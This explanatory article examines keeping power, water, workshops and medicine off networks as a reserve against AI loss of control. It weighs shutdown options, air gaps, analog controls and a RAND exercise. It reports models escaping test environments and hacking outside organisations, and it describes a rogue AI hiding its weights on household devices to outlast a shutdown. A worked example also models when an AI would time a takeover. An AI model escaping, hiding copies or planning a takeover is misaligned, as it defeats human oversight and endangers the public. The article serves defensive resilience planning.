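# Industrial capacity kept off networks as a reserve against AI takeover

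## What is an industrial reserve that AI cannot reach?

An industrial reserve against AI takeover is productive capacity, along with its supplies and staff, set up so that no AI system can operate or disable it remotely. It consists of ordinary industries and services, such as power generation, water treatment, workshops, telephones or radio, and basic medicines. It is meant to let people survive, and later rebuild, if they lose control of AI or have to switch off the networks AI runs on.

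Suppose a town of twenty thousand people is in its second day after the government shut down the national data networks. The screens at the waterworks are blank because the reservoir readings came through a control centre in another city. An operator reads a gauge at the tank and starts the pumps from a switch on the motor cabinet. The pumps need electricity, so the town needs a power station whose crew can start it and hold it steady without instructions from the regional grid operator. In the second week a pump shaft cracks. The manufacturer is abroad and takes orders only online, but the town has a machine shop with a manual lathe, some steel bar and a machinist who has turned shafts before. The clinic uses paper charts and has enough antibiotics and insulin for some weeks, but it cannot make more.

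None of these places can operate alone for long. The clinic cannot sterilise instruments without water, the waterworks cannot pump without power, and the power station eventually needs the machine shop. Outside help may not come. George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, points out in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that American disaster relief works by moving crews and supplies from unaffected regions into the affected one. An AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once, leaving few crews or supplies to send. A nationwide network shutdown would have much the same effect, whoever ordered it.

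### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which "one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control" and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, and others think it likely enough, given how bad it could be, to deserve preparation now. The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would permit loss of control.

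Some of those signs have since appeared outside the laboratory. In July, as Franco recounts, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. These incidents fall well short of the Report's definition, but they bear on access, which is one of the conditions that affect the risk, according to the Report. Access means the channels through which an AI system can affect the world. An industrial reserve is an attempt to keep some machinery outside those channels.

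Most modern machinery is inside them because of operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and production lines. OT is distinct from the office computers that handle email and invoices, but problems with those computers can still stop the machinery. When criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline in the United States in 2021, they hit accounting and billing systems, yet the attack still disrupted the flow of fuel to the East Coast. Franco suspects that the company had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart.

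An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. Analog control uses mechanical, hydraulic or electrical devices that run no software, such as a float valve that closes a tank's inlet as the water rises. Manual operation means that people at the site run the equipment without automated control. A plant can have any one of these without the others. A factory behind an air gap may use a lot of software, and the gap will not stop a faulty or malicious program that somebody carries in on a laptop from running there. A float valve is analog but not manual, because it works without an operator.

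### Four forms of reserve

In a plant that runs every day without an outside connection, staff take readings, order supplies and correct faults on site, so an emergency changes little about their routine. Without remote monitoring, the owner has to pay for a larger workforce every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. There is therefore always a good commercial reason to connect the plant.

A connected plant that can isolate on command avoids much of that expense. It normally uses networks, but its operators can cut the links and keep working. The government guidance CI Fortify aims for this ability. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends the same design for water and energy systems, with local human control ready for use when the networked controls are down or cannot be trusted. The paper does not call for a general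 return to manual operation. It adds that existing infrastructure often lacks such a fallback, largely because of cost or operators' confidence in their outer defences.

The weak point of these plants is the staff. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms can keep services going when an AI component fails, calls a fallback "fictional" if it relies on a manual process the firm has since dropped or allowed to decline. By its standard, human oversight counts as protection only if the firm staffs the manual process, maintains the necessary skills and practises often enough. Keeping written instructions in the control room costs little, but provides almost no protection on its own.

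A laid-away plant is a factory or set of machines that its owner preserves unused for an emergency. It earns nothing and needs few people, and an attacker cannot attack it over a network while it is disconnected and without power. However, it is slow to start, and a crew able to start it must be available in an emergency.

Stockpiles are the simplest form of reserve. A barrel of diesel or a crate of bearings is not connected to any network, and people can use either on the first day. Many goods spoil, so the managers of a well-run stockpile rotate it, using and replacing stock before it gets too old.

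| Form of reserve | Readiness | Yearly cost | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant isolated every day | Immediate, since it is already running | High: extra staff and lost efficiency | Someone connects it for convenience |
| Connected plant that can isolate on command | Hours to days, if the staff have practised | Moderate: drills, local controls, spare staff | The manual fallback exists only on paper, or the intruder is already inside |
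| Laid-away plant | Weeks to months, sometimes longer | Low to moderate: storage, inspection, upkeep | Machines decay and the people who knew them leave |
| Stockpile | Immediate | Low to moderate: storage and rotation | It runs out or expires |

These rankings are rough and have exceptions. A village hand pump costs almost nothing to keep isolated, while a drug factory would cost a great deal.

Being able to make goods differs from holding them in how long the supply lasts. If a town has a stock S and uses c per day, the stock lasts S/c days. Local production of p per day extends this to S/(c − p) days, and once p reaches c, the stock stops shrinking. Suppose the clinic holds 9,000 doses of an antibiotic and uses 100 a day, so its stock lasts 90 days. A laboratory that makes 50 doses a day extends this to 180 days, and one that makes 100 maintains the stock for as long as the laboratory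 can keep running.

Productive capacity has its main advantage on that last condition, because some of it can renew itself. The machine shop that turned the pump shaft can also cut a new gear for its own lathe. How far this goes depends on closure, the share of its own parts and inputs that a set of machines can make. No single town would come close to full closure. It cannot make steel or precision bearings, so its stock of bearings limits how long the lathe can run, just as the cupboard limits the clinic, but over years instead of weeks.

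A reserve factory also needs a stock of finished goods for people to use while it starts up. If the factory takes T days to reach full output and people use c units a day, the stock must be at least c × T. A town with 90 days of medicine and a factory that needs 120 days to start would have no medicine for a month.

### Three situations in which people might need it

The forms of reserve are not equally useful in every emergency, and discussions of the subject tend to mix together three rather different ones.

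Containment is a deliberate shutdown in which people stop an AI system by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks or power. Everyone else depends on much of this infrastructure too. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe how AI is becoming essential to managing grids, transport and communications, while also depending on power, water and telecommunications.

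More precise off switches would spare the town most of this. No single switch turns off all AI, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes controls that let an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account. It also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that stop working without valid authorisation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI*, suggests that providers should be able to switch customers to weaker, safer models while the dangerous ones are off. If measures like these worked, nobody would have to interfere with the national networks, and the case for a reserve would be weaker.

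Cutting the electricity is probably not a dependable way to stop an escaped AI system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it quickly and lawfully. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and even then officials might struggle to find the hardware. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A regional blackout could therefore cut off a town's electricity without stopping the AI system.

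Recovery after a partial takeover is harder because the people in the town cannot choose when it starts. Some plants no longer work, and others seem to work but have controllers that nobody can trust. A plant that disconnects from networks on command may have done so after the intruder was already inside. Equipment that was never connected is the most valuable in this situation.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines p_cat as the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe that comes about through AI, and Q_cat as the probability that, given such a catastrophe, people avoid the existential outcomes. This requires humanity to survive and to keep or regain sufficient civilisational capacity and meaningful agency. The probability of an existential outcome by this route is therefore p_cat × (1 − Q_cat). Prevention lowers p_cat, while a reserve mainly raises Q_cat. As an illustration,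 if p_cat is 10% and a reserve raises Q_cat from 50% to 60%, the risk falls from 5% to 4%. Prevention would achieve the same reduction by cutting p_cat to 8% with Q_cat still at 50%. The paper argues for building independent backups, replacement capacity and alternative communications before any crisis.

Gradual dependence on AI does not begin on any particular day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare this with utilities' decision in the 1990s to begin connecting their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since.

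A stockpile or a mothballed plant does little against this kind of drift, because no clear warning would ever prompt anyone to use it. A waterworks that people run by hand every week helps more, because it maintains the skills they would need to refuse further automation.

### How far the idea has got

As of December 2026, no government or research institute appears to have proposed a dedicated reserve covering power, manufacturing, communications and medicine together. The idea can be found in a few short proposals and in parts of programmes with other aims.

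The idea behind such a reserve is older than the current worry about AI. In 2017 Emily Frye and Quentin Hodgson of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, urged the United States to preserve copper telephone networks and pneumatic water pumps as a hedge against a disruptive cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Experts Call For Preserving Copper, Pneumatic Systems As Hedge For Cyber Risk*. *Ready for Life without the Internet* (Weinberg, 2026) comes closest to the full idea. Weinberg, a philosopher, argued for "non-network redundancy" after current and former Anthropic employees had publicly warned about how dangerous AI could be.

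Franco asks for fallback procedures that work without information technology, low-technology backups for manufacturing and transport, and local stores of medicine, fuel, food and water. He borrows the US military's rule of planning a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means for every essential system. His essay outlines a policy but doesn't specify plants, quantities or a budget.

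The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has organised work that partly covers such a reserve. Its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, which began in August 2026, brings AI and security specialists together with the people who run water, power and health services, on the view that solutions "will often come from non-cyber-oriented approaches". The sprint covers life-safety functions in general and includes industrial capacity only where those functions need it.

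In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, published by the US research institute RAND, Price (2026) argues for a related reserve made up of workers. Price warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent automation is imminent. A position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, proposes research on a similar Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. Both proposals would keep people ready to work, but neither specifies what machinery they would run.

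Planning for AI loss of control has mostly dealt with the AI system rather than the town. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also for RAND, recommends shared definitions, escalation protocols and faster containment, but its main recommendations don't include a reserve of industrial capacity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes society's ability to withstand containment in a response framework, but leaves a fuller treatment of medical supply and power to future work. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher finds that no state has acted even on those results.

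## What would a reserve change if control of AI were lost?

An industrial reserve can reduce the harm people suffer while responders try to stop an AI system, though it cannot stop the system itself. By reducing that harm, it may affect whether anyone tries. The amount of harm depends mostly on how much infrastructure responders have to switch off. Gruetzemacher divides the measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt one facility at most, as when a developer isolates its own data centre. In Class 1, authorities shut down groups of data centres, cut or divide networks and disable autonomous robots. In Class 2, they shut down electricity and production over a wide area, accepting a catastrophe because they expect something worse if they do nothing.

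People in the town of twenty thousand would not notice a Class 0 response. In Class 1 they would lose the screens at the waterworks, card payments and online orders, and in Class 2 they would also lose the grid. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would use it only if humanity were about to lose power over its own affairs.

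A shutdown also has to last until people have removed the AI system, or the danger returns when they reconnect. Gruetzemacher describes how a system might prepare for a shutdown by splitting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among many household devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. The program would restart the model when reports suggested that the shutdown was ending. Nobody knows how long it would take to find and delete such copies, so a reserve might have to last for two weeks or two years.

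Gruetzemacher recommends two forms of resilience. The first keeps AI systems stoppable. For example, robots could contain hardware that switches them off unless people regularly renew a cryptographic authorisation, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm would also work if a rogue state controlled it. The second form of resilience makes shutdowns survivable, with priority for food, medicines and backup power. An industrial reserve would mainly serve this purpose.

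There are four arguments for keeping a reserve: more people would survive a shutdown, leaders would be more willing to order it, an AI system might be less likely to attempt a takeover, and survivors would have something to rebuild from. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Surviving a shutdown

The most detailed estimates of what a long shutdown would do come from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) lists a deliberate global blackout to stop a rogue AI among the events that could halt industry, along with solar storms, cyberattacks and severe pandemics. In its scenario, telephones, the internet, water utilities and fuel extraction would all fail without electricity.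 Transport would then run short of fuel, so the parts engineers need to repair the grid would not arrive, and the blackout would continue. People in cities would soon have trouble getting water. Food would take longer to run out, but the world stores only a few months' worth.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would also shrink harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. It fits a statistical model to maps of present yields and of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery use, then simulates farming without industrial supplies. In the first year, while farmers ration their stocks, yields are down by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks run out, yields are down by 35% to 48%, and by 75% in some of the worst-affected regions. Most African countries would lose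 less. The model leaves out modern seed varieties for lack of data, so the true losses would probably be larger.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models how the later, larger losses would affect the food trade and finds that most countries would lose between 25% and 50% of their food imports. In the model, each country cuts its exports in proportion to its harvest. Governments facing hunger at home might well stop exporting altogether, which would be worse for importers.

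These are worst-case figures for a global loss of power that lasts more than a year. A network shutdown that left the electricity on would harm farming much less, as long as fertiliser plants and refineries could run without outside connections, which is the ability CI Fortify aims for. A two-week shutdown would hardly affect the harvest unless it came during sowing or reaping. For the town, water and medicine are urgent in the first days, food becomes urgent after some months, and the poor harvest follows in the next year.

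Denkenberger and colleagues think that even pre-industrial yields could feed everyone in the world, but many people live far from the food and there would be much less transport. Their proposed preparations therefore deal largely with communication and planning, and are cheap, at about $30 million in one of the paper's two models and $50 million in the other.

About $5 million of this would pay for a radio network. It would have ten large shortwave stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 smaller receivers with backup power, which could print messages when connected to a laptop and printer. About 80% of the world's population would be within roughly 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor transport. The rest of the money would go on instructions and government plans. The instructions would explain how to treat water, keep warm, build wood-burning stoves, make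 hand tools and convert a light vehicle so that an animal can pull it. Researchers would test them on untrained people and correct them. The plans would set out where to move people who could not get water, shelter or food where they were.

Forty million dollars would buy almost no industrial capacity. Denkenberger and colleagues considered stockpiling industrial goods and several years' worth of food, and judged both too expensive. They were planning for life without industry, whereas an industrial reserve is meant to keep some industry going and would certainly cost far more than $40 million. They put the cost of protecting the American grid alone against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses at roughly $20 billion. The cheap preparations are worth having with or without an industrial reserve, because a town with a working pump and lathe still needs to hear from the capital, and needs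 to know how to make water safe with bleach if its reserve fails.

### Willingness to order a shutdown

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they expect the public to survive it. A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be.

Let p be the probability that an AI takeover is under way and L the loss if it succeeds. If leaders do nothing, the expected loss is p × L. Suppose instead that they order a shutdown, which costs C and has a probability s of stopping a real takeover. They pay C for certain, and they still face an expected loss of p × (1 − s) × L from takeovers that the shutdown fails to stop. Shutting down is the better choice if

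p × s × L > C,

which means that the threshold for p is C / (s × L). With L = 100, s = 0.5 and C = 20, leaders should shut down once p exceeds 0.4. If a reserve cuts C to 5, the threshold falls to 0.1.

| Probability of takeover | Expected loss without a reserve | Expected loss with a reserve | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 (no shutdown) | 5 (no shutdown) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 (no shutdown) | 15 (shutdown) | 5 |
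| 0.3 | 30 (no shutdown) | 20 (shutdown) | 10 |
| 0.6 | 50 (shutdown) | 35 (shutdown) | 15 |

The table separates the survival argument from the willingness argument, and it leaves out the cost of the reserve. At a probability of 0.6, leaders would shut down with or without a reserve, so the whole benefit is that people suffer less. At 0.2 and 0.3, leaders would shut down only if they had a reserve.

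Gruetzemacher proposes a similar test, in which authorities would move to a class of containment when the incident does about as much damage as the containment would. The calculation here also allows for the chance that the shutdown fails.

One objection is that L should be far larger, because many people would set it thousands of times higher than C if it stands for human extinction. With L at 10,000 and the other figures unchanged, the threshold is 0.4% without a reserve and 0.1% with one, so a leader who followed the rule would act on the first serious warning either way. Real leaders might still hesitate, because the harm from a shutdown is certain and the public would blame them for it, while nobody would see the takeover they had prevented. The willingness argument depends on this hesitation, which a reserve would ease by making the certain harm smaller.

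A lower threshold also means more shutdowns on false alarms. If ten alarms each have a 0.2 probability of being real, leaders who follow the original figures ignore all ten without a reserve and shut down for all ten with one, which loses 50 in total. On average, eight of the alarms are false, so 40 of that 50 is lost to needless shutdowns. Two are real, and shutting down stops one of them, which saves 100. The policy is worth it on these numbers, but the public would have lived through eight needless shutdowns and might not accept more.

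Each false alarm also uses up diesel and medicine, so the loss from the next shutdown is greater than 5 unless somebody has refilled the stores. Because weaker evidence would now be enough for a shutdown, a hostile state could more easily provoke one by faking signs of a takeover.

The zero in the first row of the table is probably too low, because a reserve would also be useful in lesser emergencies. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents well short of a catastrophe to become a normal part of life. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how failures will interact. If Jackson is right, a waterworks that can run offline would be useful even if no AI system ever attempted a takeover.

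### How officials reacted in an exercise

A RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency provides some evidence of how officials might think in such a crisis, though none of the participants had a reserve to rely on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, which began in the spring of 2025. In each two-hour session, a group played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The four groups had fifty members in all, about a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts.

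The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

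The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for war if China had attacked, but to get China's help at once if a rogue AI had, and they could hardly do both. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as improving cyberdefences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An industrial reserve has the same advantage, because the town needs water regardless of who attacked the pumps.

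All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of networked machines. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know the social and economic effects of their emergency measures, and asked for plans to avoid catastrophic effects on residents. In the second turn, every group wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications and that the government would need another way to talk to companies and allies.

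This fits Gruetzemacher's argument, because the players cared about the harm a shutdown would do and had no idea how large it would be. But it doesn't show that they would have acted sooner with a reserve. To find out, RAND could give some groups a country with working backups and others a country without them, and compare when each group orders a shutdown. Smith and colleagues mention a related idea, a future version of the scenario in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure.

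### Whether a shutdown would work

The calculation also depends on s, the chance that a shutdown stops the AI system. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer considered none of them reliable. (The circle of researchers here is small. Vermeer also helped write the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND.)

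The most destructive measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead in space. The pulse induces voltages that can destroy electronics on the ground. At full strength, it would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the grid around them did not. The pulse is also near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150.

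The electromagnetic pulse would also disrupt power, telecommunications and computing, possibly for a long time. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launch for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI system had shielded robots or backups elsewhere, people would have damaged the equipment they needed to fight it. The pulse could also damage an industrial reserve, although machinery without electronics would be much safer.

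Shutting down the internet avoids the nuclear danger, but there is no single place to do it. One approach is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired, but an AI system could keep using the numerical addresses.

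The largest network providers could also withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable system might find its own routes. Physically disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic lines and private networks would remain.

An internet shutdown would harm industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces. Vermeer expects the harm to be massive if nobody has prepared. The shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

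The remaining measure is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. It could run on whole data centres, while its target might have to steal computing power.

Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown and would do less damage to infrastructure. But they are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. A hunter under tight human control may be too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Digital vermin would presumably slow the computers in hospitals and utilities too, so a town might need its manual controls even under this measure, the mildest of the three.

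Vermeer left out local steps, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and thinks governments would have better options if they had planned together before the crisis. Still, s may be well below the 0.5 in the example. If s is 0.1, with L at 100 and C at 20, the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach, so leaders should never shut down. With a reserve that cuts C to 5, the threshold is 0.5, and a shutdown makes sense only when takeover is more likely than not. A reserve might also raise s somewhat, because a country that can live offline for six months has longer to search for hidden copies than one that must reconnect after ten days.

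### Deterrence

Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience would deter an AI system from trying to take over. A system that plans ahead would expect a takeover to be less likely to succeed if people could survive shutting down its infrastructure. The threat must be credible, and a threat to switch off the power is not very credible if doing so would kill a large part of the population. Deterrence applies only to a system that deliberately works against human control, not to accidents such as several AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to step in. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such accidents, and these would not depend on a leader's willingness to act.

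A system that expects a shutdown might act earlier. Gruetzemacher concedes that AI systems may take significant risks if they know that developers will soon replace them. According to *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a misaligned system would normally want to design a successor that shares its goals, but it may not know how to do this safely. It might then decide to escape while it still can.

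Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. Without a reserve, it has a 30% chance of success if it acts now. If it waits, the chance rises to 60%, but there is a 40% risk that people replace it or shut it down first. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is more than 0.3, so it waits. Now suppose that people build a reserve and become more willing to shut the system down. Its chance of success falls to 20% now and 40% later, and the risk that it is replaced or shut down first rises to 60%. Waiting is then worth only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is less than 0.2, so it acts now.

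Whether the AI system attempts a takeover at all depends on what it expects if it stays under human control. If it values that outcome at 0.25, the reserve deters it, because cooperation was less attractive than a later takeover before the reserve existed and is now the best choice. If it expects deletion and values cooperation at 0.1, the reserve leads it to make the attempt sooner. This isn't necessarily bad for people, since the chance of a successful takeover has fallen from 36% to 20%, but the attempt could come while the reserve is still half built.

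The numbers are invented, and with others the system would be deterred more easily or not at all. To be deterred, it would also have to know about the reserve, and it could then plan an attack on it. Denkenberger and colleagues considered a similar problem with human attackers. Terrorists who want to destroy civilisation might give up if they knew of a good backup plan, but the same plan might lead governments to spend less on protecting the grid. They assumed the two effects would roughly cancel out. Deterrence is the weakest of the four arguments, and it would be unwise to build a reserve for that reason alone.

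### A base for recovery

A reserve that survived would be just as useful after a partial takeover or a solar storm as after a deliberate shutdown. Denkenberger and colleagues think losing industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly, but they give several reasons why civilisation might not return to its present state. Earlier generations have used up the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach, the climate may be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, and people may permanently lose technical knowledge. A working power station and machine shop would help with the scarcity of resources and the loss of knowledge, because people could repair what they have and keep practising their trades.

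Nobody knows how much this matters for the long run. In 2018 Denkenberger and colleagues asked the audience at an Effective Altruism conference how much of humanity's long-term potential a global loss of industry would destroy. The average answer was 16%, while Sandberg's estimate was 7%. They disagreed far more about the benefit of spending about $30 million on preparation. The audience's answers implied that it would reduce the loss by 40%, compared with 3% for Sandberg. The audience had just heard a presentation on the subject, which may have made them more optimistic.

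A reserve could also let people recover more cautiously. Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities might restore the power and leave the networks off, or even replace the computers and network equipment entirely, which would give almost complete confidence that the AI system was gone. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage were already close to existential. People would be strongly tempted to reconnect, though less so in a town whose waterworks, clinic and machine shop could run offline for a year. The town still could not make the new computers itself, and the factories that make them would have to restart without using the old ones.

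## What puts a machine beyond remote reach?

There are several degrees of isolation between an ordinary connected plant and one that people run by hand. A pump at the town's waterworks can illustrate the differences. Normally, a small industrial computer called the controller starts and stops the pump according to the water level in the tank. Staff at a control centre in another city monitor the level over a network and can override the controller.

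*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes four ways to manipulate equipment like this. An attacker can block the tank's low-level signal to the controller, feed the controller a false reading, send the pump a false command, or corrupt the controller's calculations.

### Separation on a shared network

The cheapest protection is software separation. Pump data and office email pass through the same switches, whose settings keep the two apart. An intruder who takes over the switches can change those settings, which makes all four attacks possible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, government guidance on isolating vital systems, describes such controls as "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a stopgap.

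Encryption works better when the pump's data has to cross lines owned by someone else, such as a telephone company. A device at each end scrambles the messages and checks that they come from the other end. An outsider on the line then can't read or forge messages but can still cut the line, so the pump has to be able to run without it. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to treat every rented line as potentially hostile and to use a separate encryption device, never the encryption built into the industrial equipment. None of this helps against an intruder already inside the control centre, whose false commands would arrive correctly encrypted.

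A data diode stops even those commands because it carries data in only one direction, typically from a light source on one side to a light sensor on the other. Staff at the control centre can still see the water level, but neither they nor an intruder can send anything back. An intruder could still falsify the readings on the control centre's screens, and staff might then phone the waterworks with bad advice. Many programs also wait for a reply before they send more data, and a badly installed diode blocks that reply. If a utility points a diode inwards, for example to deliver demand forecasts, false data can come in with the forecasts.

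### Encryption after December 2026

The security of an encrypted link depends on mathematics, some of which now looks weaker. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods, and consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to also resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Three days before the statement, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, had advised operators of national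 security systems to speed up the same move.

So there is no reason to think anyone can forge a command to the town's pump today, but a utility can now expect an encrypted link to stay secure for less time. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks on encryption to improve, and concludes that the best measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms. That is easy on a laptop but hard in a pump house, where equipment may stay in place for decades.

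Newer cryptography can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

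The post-quantum standards replace the methods two devices use to agree on a secret key over an open line. A small utility that only has to look after the two ends of one link can avoid that step by having a technician drive to both and load the key by hand.

### What an air gap leaves in place

With full physical separation, the pump's network shares no switches, computers or other active equipment with any other network. It can still have a link to the control centre, through which an intruder could send commands, but staff can find that link and unplug it.

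When operators disconnect a machine from outside networks, it is hard to know what else will stop working. The machine's controller may get the time from a computer at head office, and a technician may need another computer there to approve a login. The Australian Signals Directorate lists time signals, login services, digital certificates and backups among the things that control networks often share with office networks. It wants operators to build local replacements before they need them.

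Once staff unplug the link, the pump is under isolated digital control. The controller holds the tank level as well as before, and nobody outside can send it a command. Isolating a whole plant takes a rehearsed plan, but isolating one pump may only require pulling out a cable.

An air gap does not remove a fault that was in the equipment when it arrived. A program can be written to fail on a certain date, or after a certain number of starts, without any message from outside. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, is the best-known case of malicious software sabotaging machinery that had no internet connection. If AI systems help to write the programs inside controllers, a rogue system could insert a fault years before anyone had a reason to isolate a waterworks.

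Buying only from trusted suppliers would help, but there may not be enough of them. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026), Chinese manufacturers make 70% to 90% of essential grid components, including control systems. Most of this equipment is presumably sound, but a town buying one controller has no practical way to check.

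Staff can also carry new faults to an isolated controller on the memory sticks they use for software updates. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the machines used to check those sticks for malicious code may be out of date. Some controllers have a key switch that blocks new programs until someone turns the key. This guards against tampering, but a technician could still turn the key for an update that only looks genuine.

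The cryptographic findings matter even to a plant with no network connection. Manufacturers digitally sign firmware, the built-in software of a device, so that the device can reject fakes. If somebody learned to forge such a signature, a technician could unknowingly carry a malicious update to a pump. The NSA warns that the algorithms behind these signatures may be difficult to change during a device's lifetime, and that owners may have to replace the hardware.

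An air gap does not keep out faulty supplies, such as bearings made of the wrong steel. An AI system that manages a supplier's orders can still affect what a disconnected plant receives.

### Control without software

Analog control can make the worst effects of a hidden fault physically impossible. SBA Research's *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a set of slides on analog fallbacks, gives the example of a spring with a weight at its end, mounted on a spinning machine. As the machine speeds up, the weight pulls the spring outwards, and at the maximum safe speed the spring trips a valve that releases the steam driving the machine.

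A similar device on the town's pump could switch off the motor. A corrupted controller could still stop the pump, but it could not spin it until it broke. That matters a great deal if the town can restart a pump in a minute but would wait months for a new one. The slides quote the head of a Florida power company, who said disruption was manageable but the destruction of equipment that takes a long time to replace was not.

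Devices of this kind are used in cyber-informed engineering, an approach that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Department of Energy. Engineers who follow it assume that an attacker may get past the digital defences, and they design the plant so that the attacker still cannot cause an unacceptable result. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, which introduces a database of such "engineered controls", describes them as acting at the physical and algorithmic levels, so some of them still depend on software.

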